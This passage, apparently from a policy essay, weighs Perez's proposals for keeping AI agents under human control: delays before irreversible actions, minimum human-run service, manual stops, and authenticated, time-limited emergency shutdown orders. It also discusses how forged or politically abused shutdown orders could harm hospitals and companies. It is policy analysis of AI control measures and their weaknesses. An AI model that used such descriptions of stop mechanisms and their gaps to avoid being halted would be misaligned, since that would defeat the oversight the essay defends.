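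The most obvious objection is that a ten-minute hold on every payment would annoy millions of customers in order to catch a rare fault. Perez would therefore hold only actions whose possible harm justifies the delay, with exceptions where delay is dangerous. The SOC's agent could apply this distinction by isolating an infected computer at once, since that is urgent and reversible, and waiting an hour before deleting the computer's disk.

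Minimum service would cost more because it requires people. In the SOC example, sampling took roughly ten times as many analyst-days as a paper process. If the law required only a plan, many organisations would choose the paper process. A regulator could instead require results, such as a drill in which a hospital triages a set number of patients per hour without its AI system. This would be harder for a small rural hospital than for a large one. That is a good reason to set the required level by sector and size, and perhaps to help pay for it.

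Making a stop easier to reach increases the risk of misuse, as with the escalator buttons. Emergency orders to computing providers could also be forged. Someone impersonating the authority could shut down agents at many organisations in one afternoon, so Perez proposes authenticating every remote order. Perez also accepts that manual controls suit only hazards that a person on the spot can interrupt.

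The objection about concentration of power is harder to answer. An authority able to cut off any agent for public safety could also cut off a political opponent's agent or favour one company over another. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding when it issued the order that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5. Perez's safeguards address this kind of case. Each order would state its reasons and name the activity to be stopped. It would expire after a short period unless the authority justified it again, and it would be open to prompt review.

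These safeguards limit abuse but may not prevent its first effects. If a court lifts a wrongful order after five days, the affected hospitals will have gone five days without their agents. Dividing the power among several agencies would make abuse harder but would also slow a legitimate stop. A voluntary arrangement avoids both problems, but it can't compel anyone to act. When the Conficker computer worm spread in 2008, companies and internet registries had to work together to contain it, and a participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

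Manual controls, minimum service and delayed finality do not depend on resolving this dispute, because they give no official the power to switch off someone else's system. Minimum service would also protect people when an official uses that power wrongly.
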